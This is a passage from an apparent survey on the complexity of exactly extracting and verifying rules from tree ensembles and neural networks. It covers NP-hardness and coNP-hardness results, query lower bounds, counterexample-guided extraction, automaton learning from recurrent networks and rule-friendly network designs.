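*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) proves that it is NP-hard to find a forest's born-again tree, the smallest single tree that agrees with the forest on every input. This holds whether size is measured by depth, by number of leaves, or by one of these with the other breaking ties.

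A simple reduction from 3-SAT, similar to the proof for networks, shows that finding the smallest decision tree equivalent to a tree ensemble is NP-hard. For a formula with m clauses, we build one small tree per clause, which votes 1 if the clause is true, and add m − 1 trees that always vote 0. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees votes 1 exactly when all m clause trees do. The smallest equivalent tree is therefore a single leaf with output 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

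Vidal and colleagues note that their proof also shows it is NP-hard to verify that a given tree agrees with the forest. Guaranteeing exactness is therefore hard for forests, as it is for networks, even when the tree does not have to be the smallest possible.

Their algorithm nevertheless finds the smallest tree for a range of practical datasets. It collects every threshold that the forest uses for each feature. Together, these thresholds divide the input space into boxes, called cells, and the forest gives the same answer throughout each cell. A region is a rectangular block of neighbouring cells. The depth of the best tree for a region follows from a simple recursion:

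- If the forest gives the same answer in every cell, the depth is 0.
- Otherwise, try every threshold that cuts the region in two. For each cut, take the depth of the deeper part and add 1. The smallest result is the depth of the region.

The program stores the answer for each region so that it never solves the same region twice, a technique called dynamic programming. With four features and nine thresholds per feature, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 cells and 55⁴ (about 9 million) regions. With ten features, there are 10 billion cells and about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ regions, far too many to visit.

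Vidal and colleagues reduce the work in three ways. Moving a cut to the right enlarges the left part, so the best tree for that part can only get deeper or stay the same. Once that tree is at least as deep as the best tree for the right part, no cut further to the right can do better, and the program skips them all. The program also often rejects a cut without a full search, because a region's tree must be at least as deep as the tree for any region inside it. Finally, if both parts of a cut have depth 0, the program can tell whether the whole region has only one answer by comparing one cell from each part.

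Vidal and colleagues also prove that the smallest tree is never deeper than the depths of all the forest's trees added together. This is because one can build a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Ten trees of depth 3 therefore give a tree at most 30 tests deep. This limits the length of each path, but the whole tree could still have up to 2³⁰ leaves, about a billion. Some artificial forests reach the depth limit, but the average depth in their experiments was generally lower.

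Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi (2024), in *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability*, note that the algorithm's running time eventually grows exponentially with the number of features. For larger problems, Vidal and colleagues offer a faster version that guarantees agreement but not the smallest size.

Di Teodoro and colleagues also report that the exact trees contained many regions that did not help classify the data. In the six problems studied, pruning made the trees much simpler with no apparent loss of predictive quality. But a pruned tree may disagree with the forest in the removed regions, so the user gets a more readable tree without the guarantee that it always matches the forest.

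If extraction starts from a single decision tree, exactness is easy but minimization is still hard. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, November 2026) studies trees that have different structures but give the same answer on every input. The loan neuron has several such trees. One tests income first and another tests earlier defaults first, and both have six leaves.

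A program can check whether two trees are equivalent by comparing every leaf of one with every leaf of the other. If two leaves have different outputs and their conditions are compatible, some input reaches both, and the trees disagree on it. This takes 36 comparisons for the two loan trees, and in general the time is quadratic in the number of leaves. Yet McTavish and colleagues cite a proof by Hans Zantema and a co-author that finding the smallest tree equivalent to a given tree is NP-hard.

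One method solves this problem for shallow trees by turning each leaf of the original tree into a training example. Any test that the path to the leaf doesn't settle becomes a missing value. A solver then looks for the smallest tree that classifies every example correctly however the missing values are filled in, so any tree it finds agrees with the original on every input.

They tried this on AdaBoost ensembles, which combine the weighted votes of many small trees. For many shallow ensembles, the method removed more than 15% of the leaves while preserving every decision and every probability estimate. But it simplifies each tree separately, so the reader still has to understand a whole ensemble. Vidal and colleagues' method produces a single tree, but it preserves only the decisions.

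Minimizing an OBDD means finding the variable order that makes it smallest. The order can affect the size enormously, as it did for Hosaka and colleagues' neuron with two groups of matching weights. Beate Bollig and Ingo Wegener proved in 1996 that finding the best order is NP-hard, even when starting from an OBDD for the function.

Finding the smallest DNF equivalent to a given one is harder still. Christopher Umans proved in 1998 that deciding whether an equivalent DNF of at most a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

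| Starting point | Smallest equivalent | Finding it | Checking that a candidate is equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | decision tree | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Decision tree | decision tree | NP-hard | polynomial |
| OBDD | OBDD in the best order | NP-hard | polynomial |
| DNF | DNF | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Extracting an exact tree or OBDD is hard, and an auditor who manages it may still be unable to tell whether the result is unnecessarily complicated.

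### What the theorem implies for trained networks

All the NP-hardness results depend on the assumption that P and NP are different. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the probability of this at 96% on 24 November 2026, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, was refuted. He then raised it by one point after Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different.

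The exponential time hypothesis was the stronger assumption that, for some constant c > 0, any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case on formulas with n variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it in October with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm can also count the satisfying assignments.

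OpenAI announced its own refutation at almost the same time. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possible assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such a formula, so the algorithm won't speed up any real extraction.

The refutation does affect what one can infer from NP-hardness. Shih and colleagues wrote that, because compilation is NP-hard, they did not expect an upper bound much better than their exponential one. But an NP-hard problem could still have a running time of, for example, 2^√n. For 256 inputs, that is 65,536, compared with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for 2^(n/2). Before October, researchers could sometimes use the exponential time hypothesis to rule out such algorithms, but now they can't. For OBDDs, the lower bounds on size still give good support to Shih and colleagues'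 expectation.

The theorem also concerns algorithms that must work on every network. If P ≠ NP, no such algorithm is fast. It makes no sense to call one particular network NP-hard to extract, because for any single network there is a fast program that prints the right diagram, even if nobody knows which program that is.

Trained networks could therefore be easier than the worst case, and some are. Shih and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier to predict the party of members of Congress from 16 votes. It was 91.0% accurate, and its OBDD had 630 nodes, compared with 65,536 possible voting records. From the diagram, they computed all 506 minimal sets of votes that guarantee a decision, each containing 9 to 13 votes. With 16 inputs, however, running the classifier on every record would also have been easy. Shi and colleagues' digit networks are better evidence, because they had 256 inputs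 and still compiled into diagrams with a few thousand nodes or fewer.

These successes don't show which property of a trained network makes extraction easy. The proof rules out some natural candidates, including small weights, a single hidden layer and few inputs per hidden neuron. A useful theorem would have to identify a property that trained networks usually have and that the networks built from 3-SAT formulas lack. Without such a theorem, the only way to find out whether extraction is easy for a particular network is to try it. If the attempt fails, the network may have no small diagram, or the program may not have found it.

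NP-hardness also doesn't explain why exact methods have done better on some kinds of model than on others. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for forests too, yet they write that for neural networks "faithfulness is typically not achievable", which they attribute to the networks' highly non-linear structure. Forests are easier in practice because every test compares one feature with a threshold, so the cells are boxes that a program can list and combine easily. The boundaries inside a neural network can slope in any direction and depend on many inputs at once.

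The worst case matters most when someone has a reason to hide what a network does. A dishonest lender could combine its loan network with the factoring network described above, so that the combined network approves anyone who enters the two secret primes in an unused field of the application. An auditor who tested a million random applications would almost certainly miss this. An auditor with the weights might notice the extra neurons and even work out that they multiply two numbers, but would have to factor N to find out which applications they let through.

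## Checking exactness and extracting by queries

Suppose the lender extracts the rules itself and gives them to the auditor, along with the network's weights and a promise that the rules and the network agree on every input. The auditor no longer has to find the rules, but checking them is still hard in general, and it is harder for an auditor who can run the network but cannot see its weights.

### Checking rules against known weights

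A single input on which the rules and the network disagree disproves perfect fidelity, but proving it requires showing that no such input exists. For a network built from a 3-SAT formula, the rule "always output 0" matches the network on every input if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. Checking perfect fidelity is therefore coNP-complete, even for a single rule with no conditions.

Checking an OBDD against a single neuron is easier. In one pass through the diagram, a program finds the smallest weighted sum among the inputs that the diagram maps to 1 and the largest among those it maps to 0. For the loan neuron, the smallest sum is 0.95 (savings, no income, no earlier default) and the largest is 0.10 (income, no savings, an earlier default). The threshold of 0.52 lies between them, so the diagram is exact. This check is fast even for weights with many digits, for which building the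 diagram is NP-hard. The check does not work for networks with hidden layers, because their output does not depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs.

The inputs to a ReLU network can be any real numbers, so a counterexample might have too many digits to write down. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) points out that earlier proofs overlooked this, and describes a repair that records which units are active instead of the input itself. Once the active units are known, the network is linear, and linear programming can find an input that activates exactly those units and on which the two models disagree. *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (2026) shows that the numbers in the solution need only polynomially many digits.

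### Types of rule and the 3-SAT construction

In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Adrian Wurm defines a rule as a statement of the form "if the input satisfies φ, then the output satisfies ψ" and analyses several types of rule. The thermometer network, whose output score is the difference between two readings x and y, can illustrate them.

| Type | What it can mention | Example | True? |
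|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | ranges of single values | if x ≥ 5 and y ≤ 3, the score is at least 2 | yes |
| Oblique | linear inequalities | if x − y > 1, the score is above 1 | yes |
| M-of-N | how many conditions hold | if at least two of x ≥ 5, y ≤ 3 and x − y > 2 hold, the score is at least 2 | yes |
| Monotonicity | two inputs at once | raising x while y stays the same never lowers the score | no |

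Every propositional rule is also an oblique rule, and every oblique rule is an M-of-N rule with only one condition. A monotonicity rule compares the network's outputs on two inputs, so Wurm places two copies of the network side by side and treats the pair of inputs as one longer input, which turns the monotonicity rule into an oblique rule. For ReLU networks, checking a rule of any of these types is coNP-complete.

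The hardness proof, like the earlier one for ReLU networks, turns a 3-SAT formula into a network whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. Instead of penalizing fractional inputs, this network computes one value for each variable x and one for its negation:

v = clamp(2x − 1) and v̄ = clamp(1 − 2x),

where clamp replaces negative values by 0 and values above 1 by 1. An input of 0.9 gives v = 0.8 and v̄ = 0, while 0.5 gives 0 for both. The network then adds up the values in each clause and clamps the total. If there are q clauses, the output is ReLU(sum of all clause values − (q − 1)).

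A satisfying assignment gives every clause the value 1, so the output is 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is 0 on every input. As in the earlier proof, rounding each input to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that makes some clause false. Each variable or negated variable in that clause must have been 0, since a positive value would have rounded to "true". The clause therefore contributes 0, and the other q − 1 clauses contribute at most 1 each, which is too little for a positive output. So the rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

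This rule is very simple, so the difficulty comes from the network. Wurm's proof for Boolean networks instead uses the formula itself as the rule's condition, with a conclusion that is always false. Such a rule holds only if no input satisfies its condition, whatever the network computes. The proof shows that complicated rules can be hard to check even against a trivial network, but we still need the argument about "always output 0" to show that simple rules can be hard to check.

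### Consistent and exhaustive rule sets

Wurm also asks what one can learn from the rules alone. A rule set is consistent if some network satisfies all of it, and exhaustive if it leaves at most one possible output for each input. For a single number x, the rules "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x ≥ 0, the output is 0" are consistent and exhaustive. The first rule alone is not exhaustive, because both the constant 0 and ReLU(x) satisfy it. If the second rule instead says "if x ≥ −1, the output is 1", the rules contradict each other at x = 0.

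If every extracted rule is true of the network, the rules are consistent with one another, because the network satisfies them all. A contradiction between rules therefore proves that at least one is false, and an auditor can find the contradiction without access to the network. But consistent rules may still be false of the network.

Consistency and exhaustiveness are both coNP-hard to decide for propositional rules. For consistency, Wurm combines the rule "the output is always 0" with rules that require the output to equal a formula's value on every 0/1 input. A network can satisfy them all only if the formula is unsatisfiable. For exhaustiveness, the rules require the output to be 0 wherever the formula is false and leave it open elsewhere, so they determine the output on every input only if the formula has no satisfying assignment. Both properties are easy to decide for monotonicity rules,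 because every constant network satisfies such rules, which makes any set of them consistent but not exhaustive.

### Rules that fix only constant functions

Wurm proves that if a ReLU network has real inputs and a numerical output that is not constant, then any finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules that is true of the network is also true of some network that computes a different function.

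The proof changes a non-constant network without breaking any rule. The input space contains a small box in which the output has a constant, non-zero slope and each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. The modified network first shifts every point in this box in one direction, by half the point's distance to the nearest edge, and then applies the original network. Points on the edges don't move, so the new function is still continuous, and a few extra ReLUs can compute the shift.

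For example, suppose the original network outputs its input x, and one rule says that inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 give outputs between 0.4 and 0.6. The shift moves 0.5 to 0.55, so the new network outputs 0.55 there instead of 0.5, and the rule still holds. In general, for inputs inside the box, the new network produces only outputs that the original also produces there, so they satisfy every conclusion that applies in the box. The same rules therefore fit two different functions.

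This theorem depends on two assumptions, although Wurm presents it as a limit of extracted rules in general. The first is that a rule's conclusion mentions only the output. The proof doesn't apply to a rule like "if x > y, the score is x − y", whose conclusion mentions the input, because shifting an input changes the value the rule requires. EC-DT's leaves contain formulas of this kind, which is why they can describe a ReLU network exactly. The second assumption is that the output varies continuously. A class label doesn't, so "raise the alarm if x − y > 1 or y − x > 1, and otherwise don't" determines every decision of the thermometer network. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out perfect fidelity as measured by labels.

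### Comparing two networks

A DNF can be written as a network with one hidden neuron per rule, so checking rules is a special case of testing whether two networks are equivalent. The subset-sum problem already showed that this test is hard for two threshold neurons. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, use the same problem for ReLU networks. Their first network always outputs 0. The second uses the numbers as weights on 0/1 inputs, so its weighted sum s is the total of the chosen numbers. For whole numbers and a target T, its output is

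ReLU(s − T + ½) − 2 ReLU(s − T) + ReLU(s − T − ½).

This is ½ when s = T and 0 for every other whole number s, so the networks differ on some input exactly when some of the numbers add up to T. In the earlier example of 3, 5, 6 and 7, they differ on one input if T is 12 and on none if T is 17.

The result depends on the restriction to 0s and 1s. If fractions are allowed, one can choose 3, 5, 6 and three-sevenths of 7, which add up to 17, so the networks differ. Stargalla and colleagues prove that over all real inputs, equivalence is decidable in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit bends the function along a flat boundary that runs across the whole input space. A program can subtract one network from the other, group the units that share a boundary, check that the bends in each group cancel, and then check that the remaining linear function is 0.

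Stargalla and colleagues show that the problem is coNP-complete for networks with two hidden layers, or any larger fixed number. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives a polynomial-time test for an exception, bottleneck networks with two hidden layers and generic weights, meaning weights without accidental alignments or cancellations. If either condition is dropped, the problem is coNP-hard again.

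The problem is also hard for networks with few inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that deciding whether the output is at least ½ everywhere is coNP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four units per layer. A deep network can fold an interval in half repeatedly, so the binary digits of one number can serve as many yes-or-no variables.

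| Comparison | Inputs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OBDD and one neuron | 0 or 1 | polynomial |
| Two ReLU networks, one hidden layer | 0 or 1 | coNP-complete |
| Two ReLU networks, one hidden layer | all real numbers | polynomial |
| Two ReLU networks, two hidden layers | all real numbers | coNP-complete |
| The same, bottleneck shape and generic weights | all real numbers | polynomial |

### Search, repair and repeat

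These results concern the worst case. In practice, a solver can often determine whether the rules match the network exactly by searching for an input on which they disagree. If the solver finds one, a second program repairs the rules and the search starts again. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the rules are exact. If it runs out of time, it remains unknown whether they are exact.

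*Prophecy* (2025) uses a version of this loop for neural networks. Its rules predict a label from the activations of neurons inside the network. For every other label, the solver searches for an input that satisfies the rule's condition but for which the network scores that label higher than the predicted one. If it finds none for any label, this proves the rule for the ranges of values considered. Otherwise the program narrows the allowed ranges, first for the neurons and then for the inputs, and tries again with the labels still unresolved. Narrowing the ranges makes the rule easier to prove but reduces the number of inputs it covers.

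*Free Lunch in the Forest* (2025) applies the loop to tree ensembles over the whole input space. The aim is to delete as many trees as possible and reweight the rest without changing the ensemble's decision on any input. Finding the smallest such ensemble is NP-hard. The algorithm, FIPE, alternates between a pruner, which only has to match the original ensemble on a finite list of inputs, and an oracle, which searches the rest of the input space for a point where the pruned and original ensembles disagree.

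Suppose a lender uses five small trees with equal votes. Three approve anyone with an income, one approves anyone with savings, and one approves anyone who owns a home. The majority always follows the three income trees, so one of them is enough. Starting from one applicant who has all three, FIPE could proceed like this:

| Round | Pruner keeps | Disagreement found by the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the savings tree | applicant with savings only |
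| 2 | the home tree | applicant with income only |
| 3 | one income tree | none |

Each counterexample joins the list, so the pruner cannot repeat the same mistake. The loop must end, because the trees' thresholds create only finitely many cells. The oracle searches these cells without checking them one by one. It uses variables for the path an input takes through each tree, adds constraints that keep the paths compatible, and gives the problem to an optimization solver. The solver can't handle strict inequalities, so it considers only inputs on which the original ensemble's winning class leads by at least some small ε. The guarantee is complete only if ε is smaller than the narrowest lead in any cell.

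The experiments used AdaBoost ensembles on 11 datasets. The table shows results for four of them, from a faster pruner that guarantees agreement but not the smallest size.

| Dataset | Features | Trees kept out of 50 | Trees kept out of 1,000 | Oracle calls for 1,000 trees | Time for 1,000 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (arrests) | 12 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 10 minutes |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 20 | 45 | 62 | 15 minutes |
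| Ionosphere (radar) | 33 | 27 | 114 | 156 | 2 hours |
| House-16H (housing) | 16 | 35 | 151 | 172 | 7.5 hours |

Even with 1,000 trees, fewer than 200 oracle calls were enough on every dataset. The COMPAS result is less impressive because its 12 yes-or-no features allow only 4,096 inputs, and a program could check them all. The ionosphere data has 32 numerical features, so checking every input is impossible.

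Three older pruning methods that don't check for disagreements did much worse at the same sizes. On ensembles of 1,000 trees, the best of them agreed with the original on an average of 85.7% of test inputs. Some of the difference may come from reweighting rather than from the oracle, because FIPE can give the remaining trees entirely new weights. FIPE's output is exact, but it is still an ensemble, often of dozens of trees, so it doesn't give the auditor short rules.

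### When the auditor can only run the network

An auditor who can only query the network cannot use a solver to search its weights for a disagreement with the extracted rules, and has to choose inputs and observe the answers instead. The number of queries needed can be enormous, even with unlimited computation.

To guarantee exact rules for a network with n yes-or-no inputs, a method that relies only on queries must make all 2ⁿ possible queries in the worst case. If every answer so far is 0 and one combination of inputs is untested, the function could be 0 everywhere or 1 on that combination alone. Choosing queries at random doesn't help much, since m different queries find a single combination that outputs 1 with probability m/2ⁿ.

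A single threshold neuron can compute any of these functions. For the secret input (1, 0, 1), the neuron is A − B + C ≥ 2, and its exact description is the single rule "A and not B and C". So neither a small network nor a short rule makes the problem easier. An auditor with the weights could read the secret input from their signs. With the factoring network, by contrast, the auditor has all the information and lacks only a fast way to use it. The lower bound on queries comes from missing information, so it would hold even if P = NP. For these functions, high fidelity is also far easier to reach than perfect fidelity, because "always output 0" has a fidelity of 1 − 1/2ⁿ on uniformly random inputs and would pass almost any sampling test.

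Jagielski and colleagues prove a similar bound for ReLU networks whose inputs each take p possible values. They divide the range of each of k inputs into p intervals, which gives pᵏ boxes. For each box, there is a network whose output is non-zero only inside it. Three ReLUs per input form a "tent", which rises and falls within one interval and is 0 elsewhere. If every tent has height 1, the network can add up the k tents and subtract k − 1, so that the result is positive only when all the tents are near their peaks. (The formula in the paper gives tents of height ½, so they need doubling.)

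A query with output 0 rules out at most one of the boxes, so finding the right one can take pᵏ queries. Image pixels usually have 256 possible values, so p = 256. With k = 8, the network has only 24 hidden units, but the bound is 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ queries. At a million queries per second, this would take about 585,000 years. The bound holds even if each query returns the network's exact score instead of only a label.

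Trained networks are not usually built to hide their behaviour, and Jagielski and colleagues also present an attack that recovers the weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer from its scores. The attack finds the points where the output bends, which mark the hidden units' boundaries, and calculates the weights from the slopes on either side. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to d × h for d inputs and h hidden units. The recovered network agreed with the original on 100% of the test samples. The attack doesn't produce rules, but an auditor can use the recovered weights in methods that need them. It requires very precise scores, and its assumptions exclude networks like those in the lower bound.

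### Learning from counterexamples

Learning theory offers a way around the lower bound in principle. The computer scientist Dana Angluin studied programs that learn an unknown function from a teacher who answers two kinds of questions. A membership query asks for the function's value on one input, which the auditor can answer by running the network. An equivalence query proposes a complete description of the function, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample. For the neuron with a secret input, one equivalence query is enough, because the learner can propose "always 0" and the counterexample will be the secret input.

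But answering an equivalence query means checking perfect fidelity. This is coNP-complete in general when the weights are available, and can take 2ⁿ runs of the network when they are not. The learner's efficiency therefore depends on leaving the hardest computation to the teacher. If the weights are available, a solver can answer the equivalence queries, which gives another version of the search-and-repair loop. Shih, Darwiche and Choi used this approach in 2019 to compile binarized networks into OBDDs.

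*Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations* (Persia and Ozaki, 2022) uses a learner for Horn rules, which have the form "if all these things are true, then so is this one", such as "if it is a horse and has wings, it is a pegasus". Suppose the network rejects a white, winged horse that is not a pegasus, and later a brown one. The learner keeps only what the two have in common, "horse" and "wings", and uses a membership query to check that the network also rejects this smaller description. It then tests which conclusions the network accepts for this condition. With a perfect teacher, the learner finds an exact set of Horn rules in polynomial time if one exists.

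In their experiment, the researchers used random sampling in place of the perfect teacher. They encoded data on 165 liver cancer patients as 204 yes-or-no variables, with missing values allowed. They then turned the patients' records into Horn rules and trained the network on artificial cases labelled by these rules, so the task suited the learner unusually well. After about 60 hours and 100 equivalence queries, the limit they had set, the extracted rules still disagreed with the network on 5.8% of random cases.

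Persia and Ozaki considered a formula that requires around 2²⁰⁴ samples per query. That is far more than needed here, because the formula allows for rules chosen after seeing the sample, whereas the learner proposes its rules before each new sample. For rules fixed in advance, a simpler bound requires only about 760 samples at each of 100 queries. If the rules and the network agree on all of a query's samples, their disagreement rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But small samples often contained no counterexamples, because the network rejected so few random cases, and the learner then stopped with few rules or none.

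Horn rules also can't describe most networks. If two cases satisfy a set of Horn rules, the case containing only what they have in common must satisfy it too. The loan neuron violates this because it approves an applicant with income and savings, and one with income and no earlier default (counted here as a positive fact), but not one with only income. Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, explain that the classic learner may never stop on such a target. To exclude the applicant with only income, it might propose "income implies savings", but the applicant with income and no earlier default refutes this. The applicant with income and savings likewise refutes "income implies no earlier default". Once every such rule has failed, the teacher can return the applicant with only income as a counterexample again.

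Blum and colleagues instead look for the Horn envelope, the strongest set of Horn rules that holds for everything the network accepts. Their algorithm always stops, because it uses non-Horn rules to set aside any counterexample that no Horn rule can exclude. For the loan neuron, the envelope is empty, since no Horn rule is true of all approved applicants. The number of equivalence queries is at most proportional to n(e + k), where n is the number of variables, e is the number of rules in the envelope, and k is the number of cases to set aside. For the loan neuron, k is 4, but for the committee of 21 members it is 1,048,576, one for every vote that fails. In experiments on language models, Blum and colleagues also answered equivalence queries by sampling, and extracted rules that revealed gender stereotypes about occupations.

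### Automata from recurrent networks

Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal list of numbers at each step. Finite automata are a natural rule language for them. A finite automaton is a diagram with a fixed number of states in which each symbol leads from one state to another. For example, an automaton that tracks the parity of a string of 0s and 1s, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even, needs two states, and every 1 switches between them.

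Angluin's L* algorithm learns such automata by comparing the answers that different beginnings of a sequence receive when the same endings are added. For parity, the empty string and "11" receive matching answers for every ending, so L* treats them as the same state. The string "1" receives different answers from these two, so it needs another state. A counterexample to the proposed automaton provides a new ending that separates two beginnings L* had wrongly merged.

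In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) use a trained network as the teacher. They consider exact equivalence queries "likely to be intractable" and approximate them with a second automaton, built by dividing the network's internal states into regions. When the two automata disagree on a sequence, the program runs the network on it. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. Otherwise, the regions are too coarse and the program splits one of them. If the two automata agree everywhere, the program accepts the proposal. This does not prove that the proposal is equivalent to the network, because both automata could differ from the network in the same way. In one of their experiments, the program accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

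The search for counterexamples was still much better than random sampling. On sequences of letters and balanced parentheses, each counterexample let L* handle one more level of nesting. The table shows the results for two common types of recurrent network, GRU and LSTM, after at most 400 seconds.

| | Agreement with network, their search | Agreement, random sampling | Nesting depth, their search | Nesting depth, random sampling |
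|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

No finite automaton can recognize balanced parentheses at every depth, so a network that had learned the task perfectly could not be described exactly by one. The GRU had not learned it perfectly, since the search found an unbalanced sequence that it accepted. Another network classified all of its 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples of email addresses correctly, but within seconds the search found that it also accepted "25.net", which is not an email address. The program never found a good automaton for this network. Its last proposal had 134 states and was barely better than guessing on the training data. Even a failed extraction can be useful to an auditor, because every counterexample it finds reflects how the network actually classifies that input.

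For some kinds of recurrent network, no algorithm can correctly answer every equivalence query, even with access to the weights and unlimited time. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that equivalence to a given probabilistic automaton is undecidable for ReLU networks that assign a probability or other weight to each sequence. With exact arithmetic, a recurrent network can store unlimited information in the digits of a single number and imitate any computer program, so a general equivalence test would also decide whether any given program ever halts.

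Restricting the comparison to a finite set of sequences makes it decidable but still EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. Unlike NP-hardness, EXP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without assuming that P and NP are different. Real computers store each number with limited precision, so a network running on one has finitely many internal states and is equivalent to some finite automaton. But 100 internal values of 32 bits each allow up to 2³²⁰⁰ states, far too many to examine one by one.

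## What becomes feasible when a demand is relaxed

The hardness proofs apply to an extractor that must accept any network, match it on every input and return rules that a program can query easily. Dropping one of these demands can make the task feasible, but it usually weakens what an auditor can prove from the rules. Small whole-number weights make single neurons easy to compile, and NN2Rules simplifies its rules by allowing only a short list of values for each feature. Neither restriction makes it easy to extract rules from whole networks in the worst case.

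### Networks built for extraction

A lender that has not yet trained its network can choose a design whose rules are easy to write down. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) uses networks in which each unit takes at most nine binary inputs and outputs a single bit. A unit can have many weights and even several layers, but nine bits have only 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so a program can run the unit on all of them and record the results in a truth table. The standard Quine–McCluskey algorithm then turns the table into a DNF with as few conditions as possible.

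In their worked example, a unit has 20 weights and four inputs. Its table has 16 rows, and only one of them has output 1, so the whole unit reduces to the rule "the fourth input is 1 and the other three are 0". The network applies the same unit to several groups of features, much as an image network moves a filter across a picture. If the features are male, university, married, born in the US and born in the UK, the unit first reads features one to four and then two to five. This gives two rules:

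- born in the US, not male, no university, not married
- born in the UK, no university, not married, not born in the US.

Nobody is born in both countries, so the program can delete the last condition of the second rule. The shorter rule still matches the unit on every logically possible input. A final layer gives each rule a positive or negative weight, adds the weights of the rules that hold, and predicts class 1 if the total is above zero.

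The restriction had little effect on accuracy on the datasets that Benamira and colleagues tested. On Adult, the income dataset, the truth-table network had an AUC of 0.906 and an ordinary network had 0.902. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. On HELOC, a dataset of home-loan applicants, both networks had an AUC of 0.800. On hospital data about diabetes patients, the truth-table network was 58.4% accurate and the ordinary network 60.3%. The next table shows accuracy and average rule counts for a large version, a small version whose final weights are simplified, and an ordinary decision tree.

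| Dataset | Large version | Small version | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (arrests) | 68.7%, 42 rules | 66.4%, 13 rules | 67.3%, 78 rules |
| Adult (income) | 85.1%, 288 rules | 84.2%, 130 rules | 83.7%, 398 rules |
| HELOC (home loans) | 73.3%, 807 rules | 72.7%, 82 rules | 70.9%, 70 rules |

Extraction took 7 to 17 seconds on Adult. The method also worked on genetic data with 23,689 features, where it produced 9,472 rules and was 83.5% accurate. However, a competing method that learns a weighted set of rules directly from the data matched the large version's accuracy with 16 rules on COMPAS, 16 on Adult and 104 on HELOC. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that the competing method offers a better trade-off, although it failed to converge on the genetic data.

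The table counts rules after a final step that merges units with nearly identical truth tables. This step can change the network's answers. It lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 56.5% on the diabetes data and from 84.6% to 84.2% on Adult. The final rules are therefore exact for the merged network but not for the original trained network, so an auditor can rely on them only if the lender uses the merged version.

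Some questions remain hard even when the exact rules are known. The network built from a 3-SAT formula has one small unit per clause and a final neuron that requires all of them to be true, so it has the same form as a weighted vote of short rules. If the units can read any nine features, it is NP-complete to decide whether the vote ever approves anyone. The question is easy for a single layer whose units read only adjacent features. A program can find the highest score that any input can reach by going through the features from left to right and storing the best total score for each setting of the last eight. This method no longer works with several layers or with units that read distant features.

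### Agreement on part of the input space

An auditor assessing an existing network can't choose its design, but can require the rules to match it on fewer inputs. A finite list of examples is easiest, because a program can check agreement by running the network and the rules once on each example.

Chorowski and Zurada (2011), in *Extracting Rules From Neural Networks as Decision Diagrams*, take this approach with LORE (local rule extraction). The method works on multilayer networks with discrete inputs and guarantees agreement with the network only on the training set. For each training example, it extracts a partial rule that covers the example and similar inputs. It then merges the partial rules into a decision diagram that separates inputs with a known answer from those whose answer is undetermined.

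Suppose the lender's records contain one applicant with income and savings and one with neither. The partial rules could be "approve if income and savings" and "reject if neither". The merged diagram tests income and then savings, and outputs "unknown" for applicants who have only one of them. A tree from TREPAN would approve or reject these applicants without indicating that the records contained no one like them.

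LORE's running time was proportional to the time needed to train the network. Its guarantee is weak, since a table listing the training examples would also satisfy it. How well the partial rules match the network on other inputs has to be measured. RENTT provides a stronger guarantee, because its trees match the network throughout every region that contains a training example.

An auditor can also require agreement only on plausible inputs, but in the worst case this is no easier than requiring it on all inputs. The ReLU version of the 3-SAT proof uses only inputs between 0 and 1, so the problem is already NP-hard when inputs are restricted to that range.

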